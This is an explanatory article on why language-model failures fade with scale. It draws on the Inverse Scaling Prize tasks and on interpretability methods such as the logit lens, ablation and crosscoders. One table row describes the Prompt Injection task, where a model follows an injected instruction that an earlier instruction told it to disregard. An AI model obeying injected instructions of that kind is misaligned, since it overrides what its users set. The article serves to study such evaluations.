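# When language model failures fade with scale: is the flawed computation overridden or replaced?

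## The distractor-task account and the question it leaves open

Large language models are neural networks trained on very large amounts of text to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). Their performance usually improves with scale, meaning the size of the model and the computation used to train it. On some tasks, however, performance gets worse as scale increases, which is called inverse scaling. In U-shaped scaling, performance first falls and then rises, so the largest models recover from a failure that appeared in mid-sized ones.

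A common explanation of the U-shape is that mid-sized models have learned an easier distractor task, which gives the wrong answer to the actual task, and that larger models "ignore" it. This explanation is based on the models' answers, so it leaves open what happens inside the larger models. The computation behind the wrong answer might still run while something stronger overrides it, or it might not run at all.

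Most of the examples come from the Inverse Scaling Prize, a 2022 public contest for tasks on which larger models do worse. It drew 99 submissions, eleven of which won prizes. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023), the analysis that followed, calls a model "larger" if it has more training computation, whether from more parameters (the adjustable numbers, or weights, that training sets) or from more data. It defines inverse scaling as worse performance on a task as the model gets better at its training objective, predicting text, so these failures are not signs of poor training.

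### Three stages

One of the winning tasks, NeQA, consists of ordinary multiple-choice questions with a negation added. One example is "A beagle is not a type of _____?", with the options "dog" and "pigeon". The intended task, T, is to answer the negated question, and the right answer is "pigeon". The distractor task, D, is to make the association that a beagle is a type of dog. Evaluators count the option to which a model gives the higher probability as its answer, so guessing earns about 50 per cent. A model needs some grasp of the questions to score far below that.

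According to the distractor-task account, small models can do neither D nor T. They cannot handle the multiple-choice format, so they guess. Mid-sized models handle the format and know what a beagle is but miss the "not", so they confidently choose "dog" and score below chance. The largest models do T and choose "pigeon". McKenzie and colleagues present the first two stages as a summary of what they observed and the third as a possibility at greater scale.

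In *Beyond Positive Scaling*, Zhang, Yasunaga and colleagues (2023), who created NeQA, looked for the source of the turn by measuring two skills separately in GPT-3 family models: answering the original questions, and telling a negated question from its original. The first skill improved roughly linearly with size. The second stayed low, then rose steeply past a transition point. Before that point, the models gave the same answer to a question and its negation, so getting better at the original questions made them worse at NeQA. After it, they began to give opposite answers.

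That result bears on what becomes of D, because the larger models were better than the smaller ones at saying what a beagle is. The measurements cannot show whether a large model also works out "dog" when it answers "pigeon". Zhang and colleagues also found that a stronger prompt moved the transition point to smaller models. The same model, with the same weights, can therefore fail with a bare prompt and succeed with a fuller one, which suggests that one network can contain the means to produce both answers.

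A second negation example is weaker evidence than it seems. Wu and Lo (2024), in *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, offer the distractor account as a possible explanation for U-shaped scaling on hard exam questions, and illustrate it with a question about the direction in which heat "doesn't flow". Smaller models gave the correct option, "cold to hot without external energy", an average probability of only 0.18. They gave 0.29 to "hot to cold without external energy", which would be correct without the negation, but also 0.29 to "cold to hot ever", which ignoring the negation doesn't explain. Chance is 0.25 with four options, so these averages are consistent with the models ignoring the "not" but don't show that they did.

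The first stage does not hold for every prize task either. In Resisting Correction, a model must repeat a sentence exactly, including any mistake in it, and small models mostly succeed. When announcing the first winners, the contest's organisers suggested that small models may copy well on an early version of the task, built from altered famous quotes, because they have not memorised the originals (*Inverse Scaling Prize*, 2022). If so, small models do T by simple copying, and D interferes only once a model has memorised the quotes.

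### Who proposed what

The organisers' announcement reported that small models scored near chance on NeQA and larger ones well below it, but it contained no distractor account. Wei, Tay and Le (2022) proposed that account in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*. They ran the first four winning tasks on PaLM, a family of Google models whose largest member was trained with about five times as much computation as any model in the contest, and found that performance on some of the tasks fell with scale and then rose again. They introduced the three stages as "one speculative hypothesis" and captioned their diagram of it "hand-wavy". They did not test how the recovery happens inside a model, and left the explanation to future work.

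The conference version, by Wei, Kim and colleagues (2023) under the same title, covers all eleven prize tasks and reports U-shaped scaling on six of them. It still describes the distractor-task account as "speculative" and again leaves the reason for the U-shape to later research. Later summaries tend to omit its caution that measuring how well a model does D alone would be an imperfect test, because D and T might affect performance jointly as well as compete.

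McKenzie and colleagues credit Wei and colleagues with the suggestion and define distractors more exactly. A distractor is an easier task that is either a necessary step towards answering the intended task or sufficiently similar to it. McKenzie and colleagues attribute only four of the eleven prize tasks to distractors, while Wei and colleagues propose a distractor for all eleven.

| Prize task | Distractor task, after Wei and colleagues | Intended task, after Wei and colleagues | Cause, after McKenzie and colleagues |
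|---|---|---|---|
| NeQA | Answer the question without its negation | Answer the negated question | Distractor task |
| Sig Figs | Round by decimal places | Round by significant figures | Distractor task |
| Into the Unknown | Choose the option that resembles the prompt | Choose the option that helps solve the problem | Distractor task |
| Pattern Match Suppression | Continue a pattern | Break the pattern as instructed | Distractor task |
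| Resisting Correction | Produce the likeliest continuation | Repeat the input exactly | Strong prior |
| Memo Trap | Recite a famous quote | Give the quote a different ending | Strong prior |
| Redefine | Use a symbol's common meaning | Use the meaning that the prompt assigns | Strong prior |
| Prompt Injection | Follow the latest, injected instruction | Disregard it, as an earlier instruction demands | Strong prior |
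| Modus Tollens | Give the likeliest answer, human errors included | Reason validly | Unwanted imitation |
| Hindsight Neglect | Look at how a bet turned out | Work out the bet's expected value | Spurious examples |
| Repetitive Algebra | Copy the answer of the latest example | Do the arithmetic | Spurious examples |

The disagreement is partly about labels, since almost any systematic error can count as success at some other task, but it still affects what one should look for inside a model. McKenzie and colleagues use "strong prior" for information from training that conflicts with the prompt, such as the familiar ending of a quote. "Unwanted imitation" means reproducing errors common in human text, and "spurious examples" are correct demonstrations in the prompt that also happen to fit a wrong rule. Recalling a quote, imitating a fallacy and copying the last answer need not share any mechanism,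 and a larger model could deal with each differently.

The two halves of the definition differ in a similar way. Knowing that a beagle is a dog is a plausible step towards rejecting "dog", so D may be useful to a model that answers correctly. In Sig Figs, when the task is to express 93786.33378597 to two significant digits, the right answer is 94000 and the distractor is 93786.33. Rounding to two decimal places is not a step towards 94000, so a model that can do T could do without D.

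### What "ignore" could mean inside a network

The 2022 paper says that large models "ignore" the distractor task, D, and the abstract of the conference paper says that they "avoid" it. Both verbs are compatible with two accounts of the flawed computation, which is the internal processing that yields D's answer when the input calls for T. It could be overridden, meaning that it still runs but its result is outweighed, or replaced, meaning that it no longer runs on that input. McKenzie and colleagues are no more specific. They write that in the third stage the model "becomes capable enough to perform task T", which describes an ability but not what happens to the flawed computation.

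Answers alone cannot separate the two cases, and a rough picture of the network helps explain why. These models are transformers, which are stacks of layers. For each input token, the model keeps a long list of numbers called the residual stream. Every layer reads this list, computes something from it and adds the result back. Within the layers, attention heads move information from earlier tokens to later ones. A head might carry the presence of "not" forward to the position where the model has to answer. Feed-forward blocks process each position separately and might supply the association between beagles and dogs. After the last layer, the model turns the list at the final position into logits, one score for each possible next token, and then turns the logits into probabilities.

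Because the components all add to the same state, the gap between two logits is a sum of their contributions, apart from a rescaling step just before the end. If "dog" and "pigeon" are the two candidate tokens, then

logit("dog") − logit("pigeon") = c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ,

where each c is what one component adds to the case for "dog", and a negative c favours "pigeon". Suppose, with invented numbers, that the components behind D contribute +3 and those that respond to the negation contribute −5. The total is −2, and "pigeon" gets about 88 per cent of the probability that the two options share. Now suppose that D's components contribute nothing and the others −2. The total and the probabilities are the same. The first model has overridden its flawed computation and the second has replaced it, and no score on the beagle question will tell them apart.

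Researchers therefore use tools that inspect or change the terms of the sum. The logit lens applies the model's final read-out to intermediate states to show which answer leads at each layer. If "dog" leads halfway up the stack and "pigeon" leads at the top, later layers have probably overturned an earlier preference. This evidence is indirect, because the final read-out may not fit the form of an early state, and an answer can lead at some layer without affecting later layers.

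In an ablation, the experimenter disables a component, for instance by setting its output to zero or to its average over many inputs, and observes how the answer changes. If disabling a head that responds to "not" makes the model revert to "dog", that head was suppressing the wrong answer, or at least supplying something the right one needed. A single ablation seldom distinguishes between these possibilities. The result is also hard to interpret because other components may compensate for the loss, and a damaged network can behave in ways the intact one never does.

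Activation patching allows a more controlled comparison. The experimenter runs the model on two matched prompts, such as the beagle question with and without its negation, then copies internal values from one run into the other. If copying a single head's output is enough to switch the answer, that head carries much of the effect of "not". By repeating such tests over many components, researchers try to isolate a circuit, which is a set of components that together carry out an identifiable computation. Induction heads, a well-known case, are attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and promote whatever came after it. McKenzie and colleagues point to them as the likely kind of mechanism that a model must suppress in Pattern Match Suppression, where it has to break off a sequence such as A, B, A, B. Their evidence for that task consists of output scores, so it is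 unknown whether a successful model suppresses the heads or never engages them.

### A larger model is a different network

The models on a scaling curve are separate networks, each trained from its own random starting point. Saying that a computation "persists" or "disappears" with scale wrongly suggests a single network that grows. The smallest PaLM model, with 1 billion parameters, was trained on 40 billion tokens, as Wei and colleagues report, while the 8-billion, 62-billion and 540-billion models were each trained on 780 billion. No component of the largest model descends from a component of the 62-billion one, and a head's position in one network doesn't indicate what the head in the same position does in another.

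"Persists" can therefore mean only that the larger model contains a counterpart, a computation that responds to the same inputs and pushes towards the same wrong answer by similar steps. How similar the steps must be is a matter of judgement. One head in a small model may correspond to several in a large one, or the large model may reach D's answer by a different route, in which case only the behaviour has a counterpart, not the circuit. It is even harder to establish that a counterpart is absent, since that depends on how thorough the search was and what the searcher would have accepted as a match.

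Checkpoints, the saved stages of a single training run, are all states of one network, so a researcher can follow a particular attention head from one to the next and see whether it keeps doing the same work. McKenzie and colleagues tested 15 checkpoints of Anthropic models, from early in training up to 400 billion tokens, and found that performance on some tasks got worse as training went on. Researchers can make the same kind of comparison before and after fine-tuning, which continues the training of a finished model on new data. Neither method can follow a component from a 62-billion-parameter model into a 540-billion-parameter one, because the two are separate networks.

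## Overridden, switched off, reused or absent: what each predicts

Saying that a flawed computation "persists" in a larger model could mean that the weights still allow the model to do the distractor task, D, that the model does D on inputs that call for the intended task, T, or that the result of D affects the output. A model that correctly completes "A beagle is a type of" can still do D, but this doesn't show that it does D when the question contains a "not", or that the result affects its answer.

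D is absent if researchers can find no counterpart of it in the larger model. It is switched off if the larger model's weights contain it but the input does not trigger it. If D runs, the model may override it or reuse its result as an input to the computation of T. A model that works out "dog" in order to reject it would be reusing D, and the two skills that Zhang and colleagues measured on negated questions could fit together in this way.

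One model can combine these outcomes. The same "dog" result might raise the logit of "dog" directly and also feed the step that rejects it, and D might run on some negated questions but not others. A later layer may also erase D's result partway through the network, so none of it remains in the final sum. This is still a form of override, because D ran and another computation cancelled its result, but a researcher who looked only at the final sum would miss it.

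### A two-answer illustration

Suppose that a question has two possible answers. Let t be the total support, in logits, for T's answer and d the total support for D's. Then

P(correct) = sigmoid(t − d) = 1 / (1 + e^(d − t)).

In an invented example, one model overrides D, with t = 6 and d = 4, and another has no D, with t = 2 and d = 0. In both cases t − d is 2, so their scores are the same until something disturbs the models.

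| Condition | Overriding model | Model without D |
|---|---|---|
| Undisturbed | 88% | 88% |
| t halved | 27% | 73% |
| t and d both halved | 73% | 73% |
| d set to zero | 99.8% | 88% |

When t is halved, the overriding model falls well below chance, because D's support is intact and now exceeds T's. D's support overtakes T's once T has lost a third of its own. The model without D falls towards 50 per cent as T loses support, but never below it.

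The two models stay indistinguishable if the disturbance shrinks t and d in proportion. Doubling the sampling temperature does this because the temperature divides every logit before the model draws its answer. To distinguish the two models, a stress test therefore has to weaken T more than D.

With more than two options, the distribution of errors also helps to distinguish a model that overrides D from one that lacks it. If the overriding model has two extra options with no support, halving t raises D's answer to 71 per cent, while the extra options get about 1 per cent each. A model without D needs t = 3 to reach a similar starting score of 87 per cent on four options. When t is halved, it still gives the right answer 60 per cent and each of the three wrong ones 13 per cent. Errors are therefore a sign of override when they favour D's answer, but not when they are scattered across the wrong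 options.

The same signature can appear without override. A model that has switched D off behaves like the model without D until a change in the input triggers it. If D then contributes d = 4 against t = 2, the correct answer falls to 12 per cent even though T is as strong as before. A model that reuses D can also produce "dog" if the step that rejects it fails. The model might also choose D's answer for reasons unrelated to D, such as a preference for the first option, so an experimenter needs to know how often the model picks that option when nothing in the question supports it.

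### Predictions for each fate

| Fate of D | Logit lens, on inputs that call for T | Ablating the components that suppress D | Errors under strain | Relearning D's answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overridden | D's answer rises at some layer, then falls | D's answer returns | Favour D's answer | Fast |
| Switched off | D's answer does not rise | D's answer returns only if the ablation removes what keeps D from running | Scattered, unless the strain triggers D | Fast |
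| Reused | D's answer may appear as an intermediate result | D's answer may return if the ablation removes the step that converts it into T's | Favour D's answer if the later step fails, scattered if D fails | Fast |
| Absent | D's answer does no better than other wrong answers | No specific return of D's answer | Scattered | About as slow as learning a new rule |

The relearning column is an inference from how fine-tuning works. Fine-tuning adjusts existing weights in small steps, so it should restore D's answers sooner if it only has to weaken a suppressor or re-enable a trigger than if it has to build D from scratch. Because a large model may learn any simple rule quickly, a fair test would compare how fast it relearns D with how fast it learns a second wrong rule, about as difficult as D, that it has never learned before.

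Once researchers have located D, they can also ablate it. In the example's overriding model, this raises the score from 88 to 99.8 per cent because D no longer counteracts T. A reusing model should get worse, because T loses an input it needs. If the model already switches D off, ablating it should change nothing. This test is the clearest way to distinguish override from reuse, which the logit lens may fail to do, but it only works if researchers have found the right components.

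### What a reading of an intermediate layer can show

A logit lens reading that shows "dog" as the top candidate halfway through the layers looks like direct evidence that D is running, but it is correlational. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability methods, makes this point with a twelve-layer model processing the sequence A B C A B. The lens may show C entering the top 20 candidates at layer six and reaching first place at the last layer.

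In some models, the final read-out fits intermediate states very poorly. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that the logit lens produced no interpretable predictions before layer 21 of GPT-Neo-2.7B. The paper introduced the tuned lens, which applies a learned correction to each layer's state before the read-out to bring it closer to the final format. Because the correction is trained to match the final layer's predictions, it could also make an intermediate state look more settled on the final answer than it is.

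Even with the tuned lens, a wrong answer that ranks first at an intermediate layer may not come from D. Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025) applied the tuned lens to four open-weight models in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*. In Pythia-6.9B, the ten most common tokens made up more than 75 per cent of the first layer's top-ranked predictions but only 33 per cent of the final predictions, and later layers changed almost 80 per cent of those first-layer predictions. The early predictions were guesses based on word frequency, made before the model had processed much context.

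Their results on multiple-choice questions are closer to the beagle case. The valid options rose to the top ranks within the first half of the network, and the lead then moved among them, with some preference for option A in the middle layers. In a sentiment task, "positive" led on average until the last layer. A researcher who found "dog" in the lead would therefore have to reorder the options and compare the results with those for the same question without its negation. If D is responsible, "dog" should lead wherever it is listed.

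A reading can also be accurate but short-lived. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared what successive layers add to the residual stream, using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and −1 when they point in opposite ways. If layers only built on one another, neighbouring layers should score about zero or above. In five of seven model families they averaged about −0.2, so layers tended to partly reverse what the previous layer had added. When the researchers doubled one layer's contribution, the next layer opposed it more strongly. The next layer cancelled some directions almost completely and reinforced others.

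Patrawala and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that each layer produces several candidate features and the next layer removes the unsuitable ones. If they are right, "dog" could appear and vanish within two layers as part of ordinary processing, and a brief lead would be weak evidence of a separate flawed computation that something later had to outweigh. The pattern was absent from GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models, so a lens result from one model family may not hold in another.

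The lens is still useful for finding where one answer overtakes another. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) uses it on character-counting tasks to find the point at which a model suppresses the correct answer, the reverse of suppressing D's answer. Finding that point does not establish whether the overtaken answer had any influence on the output.

### Information that is present but unused

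Researchers often look for information in a model's internal state by training a probe, a simple classifier that predicts some property from that state. If a probe can recover "dog" from a model that answers "pigeon", the information is present but may have no effect on the model's output.

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, compared what a probe for truth detects in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct with what affects the model's answers when it judges statements true or false. They split the model's internal state into features with a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses a state as a combination of a few active features out of thousands. Of the 100 features most closely aligned with the probe, only 12 were also among the 100 to which the model's answer was most sensitive. Removing features that belonged to both groups changed 13 to 27 per cent of the answers,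 depending on how many the researchers removed. Removing features that mattered only to the probe changed 6 per cent, and removing random ones changed 1 per cent.

The converse also occurs. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, trained an image model to count objects and copied internal states between pictures with different counts. In the middle layers, copying the state at an object's position could change the answer, although a probe recovered little about the total from that state. In the final layers, a probe recovered the total from the same positions more than 90 per cent of the time, but copying the states there had no effect. The study used a small vision model and synthetic images, so it shows that this can happen but not how often it does in language models.

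The logit lens can also miss information that later layers rely on. *PatchLens* (2026) notes that such information may never appear among the top-ranked tokens. Failing to read "dog" therefore does not establish that D is switched off or absent. Nor does reading "dog" establish that D is overridden, since the result may be inert.

### What goes in when a component comes out

Interventions test influence directly, but the result of an ablation depends on what replaces the component's output. Researchers may use zero, an average or, often, the component's output on an unrelated prompt. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) examined a head in the last attention layer of Pythia-160M that helped the correct answer, and found that setting the head's output to zero could raise the correct logit. There was no later component to respond to the change. The logit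 rose because removing the head's output made the state smaller, and the rescaling step before the final read-out then amplified what remained.

Activation patching uses values that occur naturally, which avoids some of these distortions but mixes two prompts in one run. Comparing two measures of a component's importance shows the effects of this mixing. The direct effect is what the component itself adds to a logit, the term c in the sum of contributions. The total effect is the change in the logit when an experimenter alters the component and lets all later components recompute.

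*Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) measured the direct and total effects of model components in Chinchilla 70B, a Google DeepMind model, on multiple-choice questions. The two measures agreed only loosely, and the two components with the largest direct effects had much smaller total effects. Lieberum and colleagues could not say why. Later parts of the model might weaken logits that are too strong, or mixing activations from two prompts might have had unintended consequences.

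### Self-repair

Other components may also compensate for an ablation. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) tested a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model on 1,209 factual prompts, replacing the output of one layer at a time with that layer's output on other prompts. Disabling an attention layer that raised the leading answer's logit often caused a later attention layer to raise it more. Some late feed-forward blocks that normally lowered the logit also lowered it less. In the middle layers, where the effect was strongest, the two responses together restored about 70 per cent of the lost logit.

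A toy model in the same paper shows why this matters for D. Let the output be y = x + f, where x is one component's contribution and f is a later component's response. Under erasure, f = −x, so y is zero whatever x contributes. Under self-repair, f is zero when x has its normal value, and f supplies the missing amount when x is removed. In both cases, removing x leaves y unchanged. If an experimenter ablates D's components and the answer stays the same, D may not have been running, or a later layer may already have been erasing its result. If ablating a suppressor does not bring "dog" back, there may have been nothing to suppress, or another suppressor may have compensated.

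Rushing and Nanda extended the work to single heads, ordinary text and several model families. They found self-repair in all of them, but it was partial and varied greatly from one token to the next. Rescaling may account for about 30 per cent of it. They concluded that self-repair was unlikely to have a single mechanism.

*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) shows that the compensating components are hard to find in advance. Its main example is a known circuit in GPT-2 small that completes sentences such as "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Three attention heads help to write the name. Ablating all three reduced the logit margin between the two names only from 2.57 to 2.29, because eight backup heads compensated. The paper also proves that measuring one component at a time in an intact model can give identical results for a perfectly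 dormant backup and an irrelevant component. The results differ only once the main components are disabled.

The proof concerns backups, but a distractor computation that is switched off poses the same problem, because it may look exactly like an absent one on inputs that call for T. One way around this is to run the model on inputs that call for D. Another is to measure how much each component's importance grows after removing the main set, as Gong and colleagues do. Their method separated the documented backup heads from the others with a score of 0.94, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The best measure taken from the intact model scored 0.67.

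*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) disputes that such components are dormant. The researchers studied four models from different families as they judged statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried more than half of the effect on the verdict. The researchers reduced the signal of these neurons in steps, through zero to its value for the opposite verdict, and measured how other components responded. If a backup switches on when the main signal fails, its contribution should stay flat and then jump. Instead, most contributions changed linearly. Of the 81 components tested, 68 had a reliable slope, and 52 of these moved against the main signal. These 52 were already opposing the main signal in the intact model, so ablation did not switch them on.

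This is the difference between switched off and overridden, applied to single components. The evidence is limited because Ahmad and colleagues chose components whose weights point towards words for truth or falsity and, as they note, tested too few intermediate doses to rule out every other smooth curve. They also attribute at most 4.5 per cent of the response to rescaling, far below Rushing and Nanda's estimate, though on a much narrower task. Their procedure would suit a distractor task well. A researcher could gradually weaken a suspected suppressor and see whether D's answer gains support steadily, as override predicts, or appears only past some threshold, which would suggest a computation that had been off.

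Compensation can also occur without ablation. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) reports it in Pythia-410M after quantization, which stores weights at lower precision to save memory. The damaged heads stayed active but contributed less, and other parts of the model made up some of the loss. A compressed model that keeps answering "pigeon" may therefore be succeeding because of compensation, not because D is absent.

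### Matching computations between models

To conclude that D is absent from a larger model, we need a way to recognise its counterpart there, and position doesn't reliably identify it. *Architecture, Not Scale* (Venkatesh, 2026) looked for the most important head in the name-completion task across three sizes of two model families. In Pythia, it was in layer 8 of the smallest model, layer 12 of the middle one and layer 16 of the largest. In Qwen2.5, it was in layer 23 of the smallest model and in the first layer of the other two.

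The models also differed in how many attention heads had to be ablated to disable most of their ability to continue repeated sequences: 22 to 28 in the two larger Pythia models and two to six in the Qwen2.5 models. Venkatesh attributes this difference to the design of the attention layers, but acknowledges that the families also differ in training data and method. In the two larger Pythia models, different heads mattered for easy and difficult facts, so a search with one set of prompts can miss a counterpart that another set would reveal.

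Crosscoders offer a way to compare models without relying on position. A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder that researchers train on the internal states of two models as both process the same text. It describes the two states with a single list of features, then reconstructs each model's state with a separate decoder. Every feature therefore has one decoder vector per model, and the vectors' lengths indicate how much the feature contributes to each. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) gives the usual measure for models A and B:

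R = ‖d_A‖ / (‖d_A‖ + ‖d_B‖),

where d_A and d_B are the feature's decoder vectors. A value near 1 means that the feature belongs to A alone, a value near 0 that it belongs to B alone, and a value near 0.5 that the models share it.

The method also works on a series of models. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) describes using it on models that have learned several tasks in sequence, with a decoder for each stage, so researchers can follow how a feature changes as training continues. The same approach could help test whether later training removes D or leaves it in place.

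Results for separately trained models need more caution. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* points out that the training objective favours shared features over exclusive ones, because it rewards features that help to reconstruct both models' activations. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) compared a dense network with a mixture-of-experts network, which uses only some of its parts for each token. It classed 18,940 features as shared and 4,136 as exclusive to one model, but did not find the clear gap between the groups that appears when researchers compare a model with its fine-tuned version. The paper concludes that standard crosscoders overestimate shared structure when the models' activations differ substantially. In a comparison of a mid-sized and a large model, that bias would favour the finding that D persists.

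Finding the same feature in both models also doesn't show that they share a computation. Both are likely to have a feature for dogs, whatever they do with negated questions. A matched feature is evidence of what happened to D only if it helps produce the wrong answer in the mid-sized model. The researcher then has to check whether it becomes active when the larger model is given the negated question. If it stays inactive, D may be switched off. If it becomes active, D may be overridden or reused, and the researcher has to intervene to tell which. Removing the feature should improve the larger model's answers if it overrides D and worsen them if it reuses D.

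## What scaling curves can and cannot show

Removing or tracking a feature requires access to a model's internals, which few outside researchers have had for the largest models on these curves. Most of the evidence on fading failures is therefore scores at different scales. These scores show how far a failure has faded. They also make some accounts of D more likely than others when researchers vary the prompt or separately test the skills involved.

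### How far the PaLM models recovered

Wei and colleagues tested PaLM models with 1, 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters on the eleven prize tasks, using the contest's prompts and scoring. They found U-shaped scaling on six tasks, though the extent of the recovery varied widely. They classed four others as inverse scaling (Pattern Match Suppression, Into the Unknown, Redefine and Prompt Injection). Performance on the remaining task, Repetitive Algebra, improved with size.

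| Accuracy (%) | 1B | 8B | 62B | 540B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindsight Neglect | 46.7 | 20.0 | 44.8 | 88.3 |
| Sig Figs | 40.8 | 37.8 | 26.8 | 59.9 |
| NeQA | 43.7 | 46.3 | 29.0 | 40.0 |
| Resisting Correction | 92.6 | 72.8 | 76.7 | 82.7 |

Hindsight Neglect shows the strongest recovery. Its prompt contains ten solved examples in which every good bet wins and every bad bet loses, followed by a bet whose outcome doesn't match its expected value. The 8B model was wrong four times out of five, which is what we would expect if it judged bets by their outcomes. The 540B model was right 88 per cent of the time.

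On NeQA, the 540B model scored 40 per cent, which was better than the 62B model, but on most questions it still chose D's answer, the option that ignores the negation. The upturn is therefore not evidence that the flawed computation had gone.

McKenzie and colleagues note that the largest PaLM model did worse than the smallest on Resisting Correction, Memo Trap and NeQA. The same is true of Modus Tollens, where accuracy fell from 100 per cent at 1B to zero at 8B, then rose to 76 per cent at 540B. The largest model did better than the smallest on only two of the six U-shaped tasks, Hindsight Neglect and Sig Figs.

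The left side of these curves is also less reliable, because the 1B model was trained on about a twentieth as much text as the others, so the first step on each curve changes both size and data. Without the 1B model, accuracy on Hindsight Neglect, Resisting Correction and Modus Tollens rises with size, and only three of the six U-shapes remain. With so few points, a single score can change how a task is classified. In an early version of the paper, Wei and colleagues accidentally swapped the 62B scores for Hindsight Neglect and NeQA, and so counted two U-shaped tasks among the first four instead of three.

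### Later models

McKenzie and colleagues also obtained results for GPT-4 and an early fine-tuned version of it. Both did well on Modus Tollens, Into the Unknown and Repetitive Algebra, and had mixed results on Pattern Match Suppression. Both scored below chance on Memo Trap, and GPT-4 did worse on it than every GPT-3 model. OpenAI separately reported that GPT-4 scored 100 per cent on Hindsight Neglect, a task on which accuracy had fallen across three sizes of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5.

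These results show that some failures faded in a later model, but not that scale was the reason. McKenzie and colleagues had no details of how OpenAI built the two models, and they doubted whether GPT-4 belonged on the same curve as its predecessors.

*Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) tested Claude Sonnet 4, o4-mini and o3 on nine of the eleven tasks. All three are reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. They all scored above 98 per cent on Modus Tollens, and most were close to perfect on Hindsight Neglect and Repetitive Algebra. On Memo Trap, the two OpenAI models improved with more reasoning, but Claude Sonnet 4 did worse with extended reasoning than without it. The study varied reasoning length, not model size, so it adds no points to the scaling curves. The three models are also more than a year old, and newer ones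 have replaced them.

Reasoning models that did well on the prize tasks could still be misled by other distractors. Gema and colleagues asked models how many fruits you have if you have an apple and an orange, but added irrelevant mathematical puzzles to the question. Claude Opus 4 was almost always right with little or no reasoning, but its accuracy fell to between 85 and 90 per cent when it reasoned at length. In their written reasoning, models often started with the irrelevant details, considered the simple answer, and then went back to the details.

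### How an intact distractor can help

The two skills that Zhang and colleagues measured on negated questions suggest how a model could recover without losing D. They give a formula for combining them. Let q be the probability that a model answers the plain question correctly, and n the probability that it treats the negated question differently from the plain one. With two options, there are two ways to be right on the negated question. The model can get the plain question right and reverse its answer, or get it wrong and fail to reverse it:

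accuracy = qn + (1 − q)(1 − n).

Three invented models show how this produces a U-shape.

| Model | q | n | Accuracy on negated questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.50 | 0.05 | 50% |
| Mid-sized | 0.90 | 0.05 | 14% |
| Large | 0.95 | 0.95 | 90.5% |

The slope of the formula with respect to q is 2n − 1, so a ten-point gain on plain questions lowers accuracy on negated ones by nine points when n is 0.05 and raises it by nine points when n is 0.95. D, which here means answering the plain question, never weakens, and the large model depends on it. If q fell to 0.5 in that model, its accuracy on negated questions would fall to 50 per cent, as one would expect of a model that reuses D.

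However, the formula assumes reuse and does not demonstrate it. A model that checked each option directly against the negated question could also score 90.5 per cent. Zhang and colleagues' measurements allow a rough check. The researchers calculate n by rescaling accuracy at telling negated questions from plain ones, so that chance (50 per cent) becomes 0 and perfect accuracy becomes 1. The table applies this to three models in the GPT-3 Text Series, a set of further-trained GPT-3 models.

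| Model | Plain questions | Telling negated from plain | NeQA, by the formula | NeQA, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| davinci | 88% | 51% | 14% | 31% |
| davinci-v2 | 94% | 95% | 85% | 56% |
| davinci-v3 | 95% | 99% | 93% | 71% |

The formula reproduces the upturn but not the scores. Zhang and colleagues intended it to explain the shape of a curve, not to predict exact results. With 100 questions, each score could be off by about ten points, but the formula misses the scores of davinci-v2 and davinci-v3 by more than that. Both models could answer the plain questions and recognise a negation, yet they often answered as if the negation weren't there. D's answer may still have been competing with the reversed one. Recognising a negation in a separate test may also be easier than applying it while answering.

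### One network, two answers

Changing only the prompt moved davinci's score on NeQA from 31 per cent with no examples to 9 per cent with several solved examples, and to 89 per cent when the examples included written reasoning. Zhang and colleagues suggest that examples without reasoning taught the model the answer format but not how the answers related to the questions. This would explain why those examples made the model give D's answer more often.

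When Wei and colleagues used one-shot prompts, which contain a single solved example, the scaling curves became U-shaped or flat on the four tasks that had still shown inverse scaling in PaLM. On Redefine, the 540B model's score rose from 44 to 69 per cent. On Pattern Match Suppression, its score rose from 0.1 to 24.4 per cent when each question came with a randomly drawn example, but only to 0.2 per cent when every question came with the same one.

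The same weights can give either answer, so a network can do T without losing D. The example may strengthen T until it outweighs D, or it may prevent D from running, and measuring accuracy doesn't show which. A larger model may also succeed with the bare prompt for a different reason than a smaller one succeeds with a fuller prompt.

More examples don't always help. McKenzie and colleagues gave models up to 72, and results improved on several tasks but got worse on Sig Figs for every model tested. On Resisting Correction, a few examples helped, but the largest numbers of examples reduced accuracy again.

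Chain-of-thought prompts, in which the example includes step-by-step reasoning, had larger effects. They raised the 540B PaLM model's accuracy from 40 to 89 per cent on NeQA, and the 8B model's from zero to 99.4 per cent on Modus Tollens. The Modus Tollens result is harder to interpret because the right answer to every question is "Yes", so a model that had only become more likely to say "Yes" could score as well as one that had learned to reason validly. However, a solved example without the reasoning left the 8B model at zero.

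Written reasoning also changes what the model computes. Each step becomes part of the input for the next, so a model can reach T's answer through text even if it cannot in a single pass through its layers. D might still run in every pass. On Sig Figs, chain-of-thought prompting reduced the 540B model's accuracy from 60 to 33 per cent, though Wei and colleagues scored these answers by exact match rather than by comparing the options' probabilities.

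### A pull that weakens but remains

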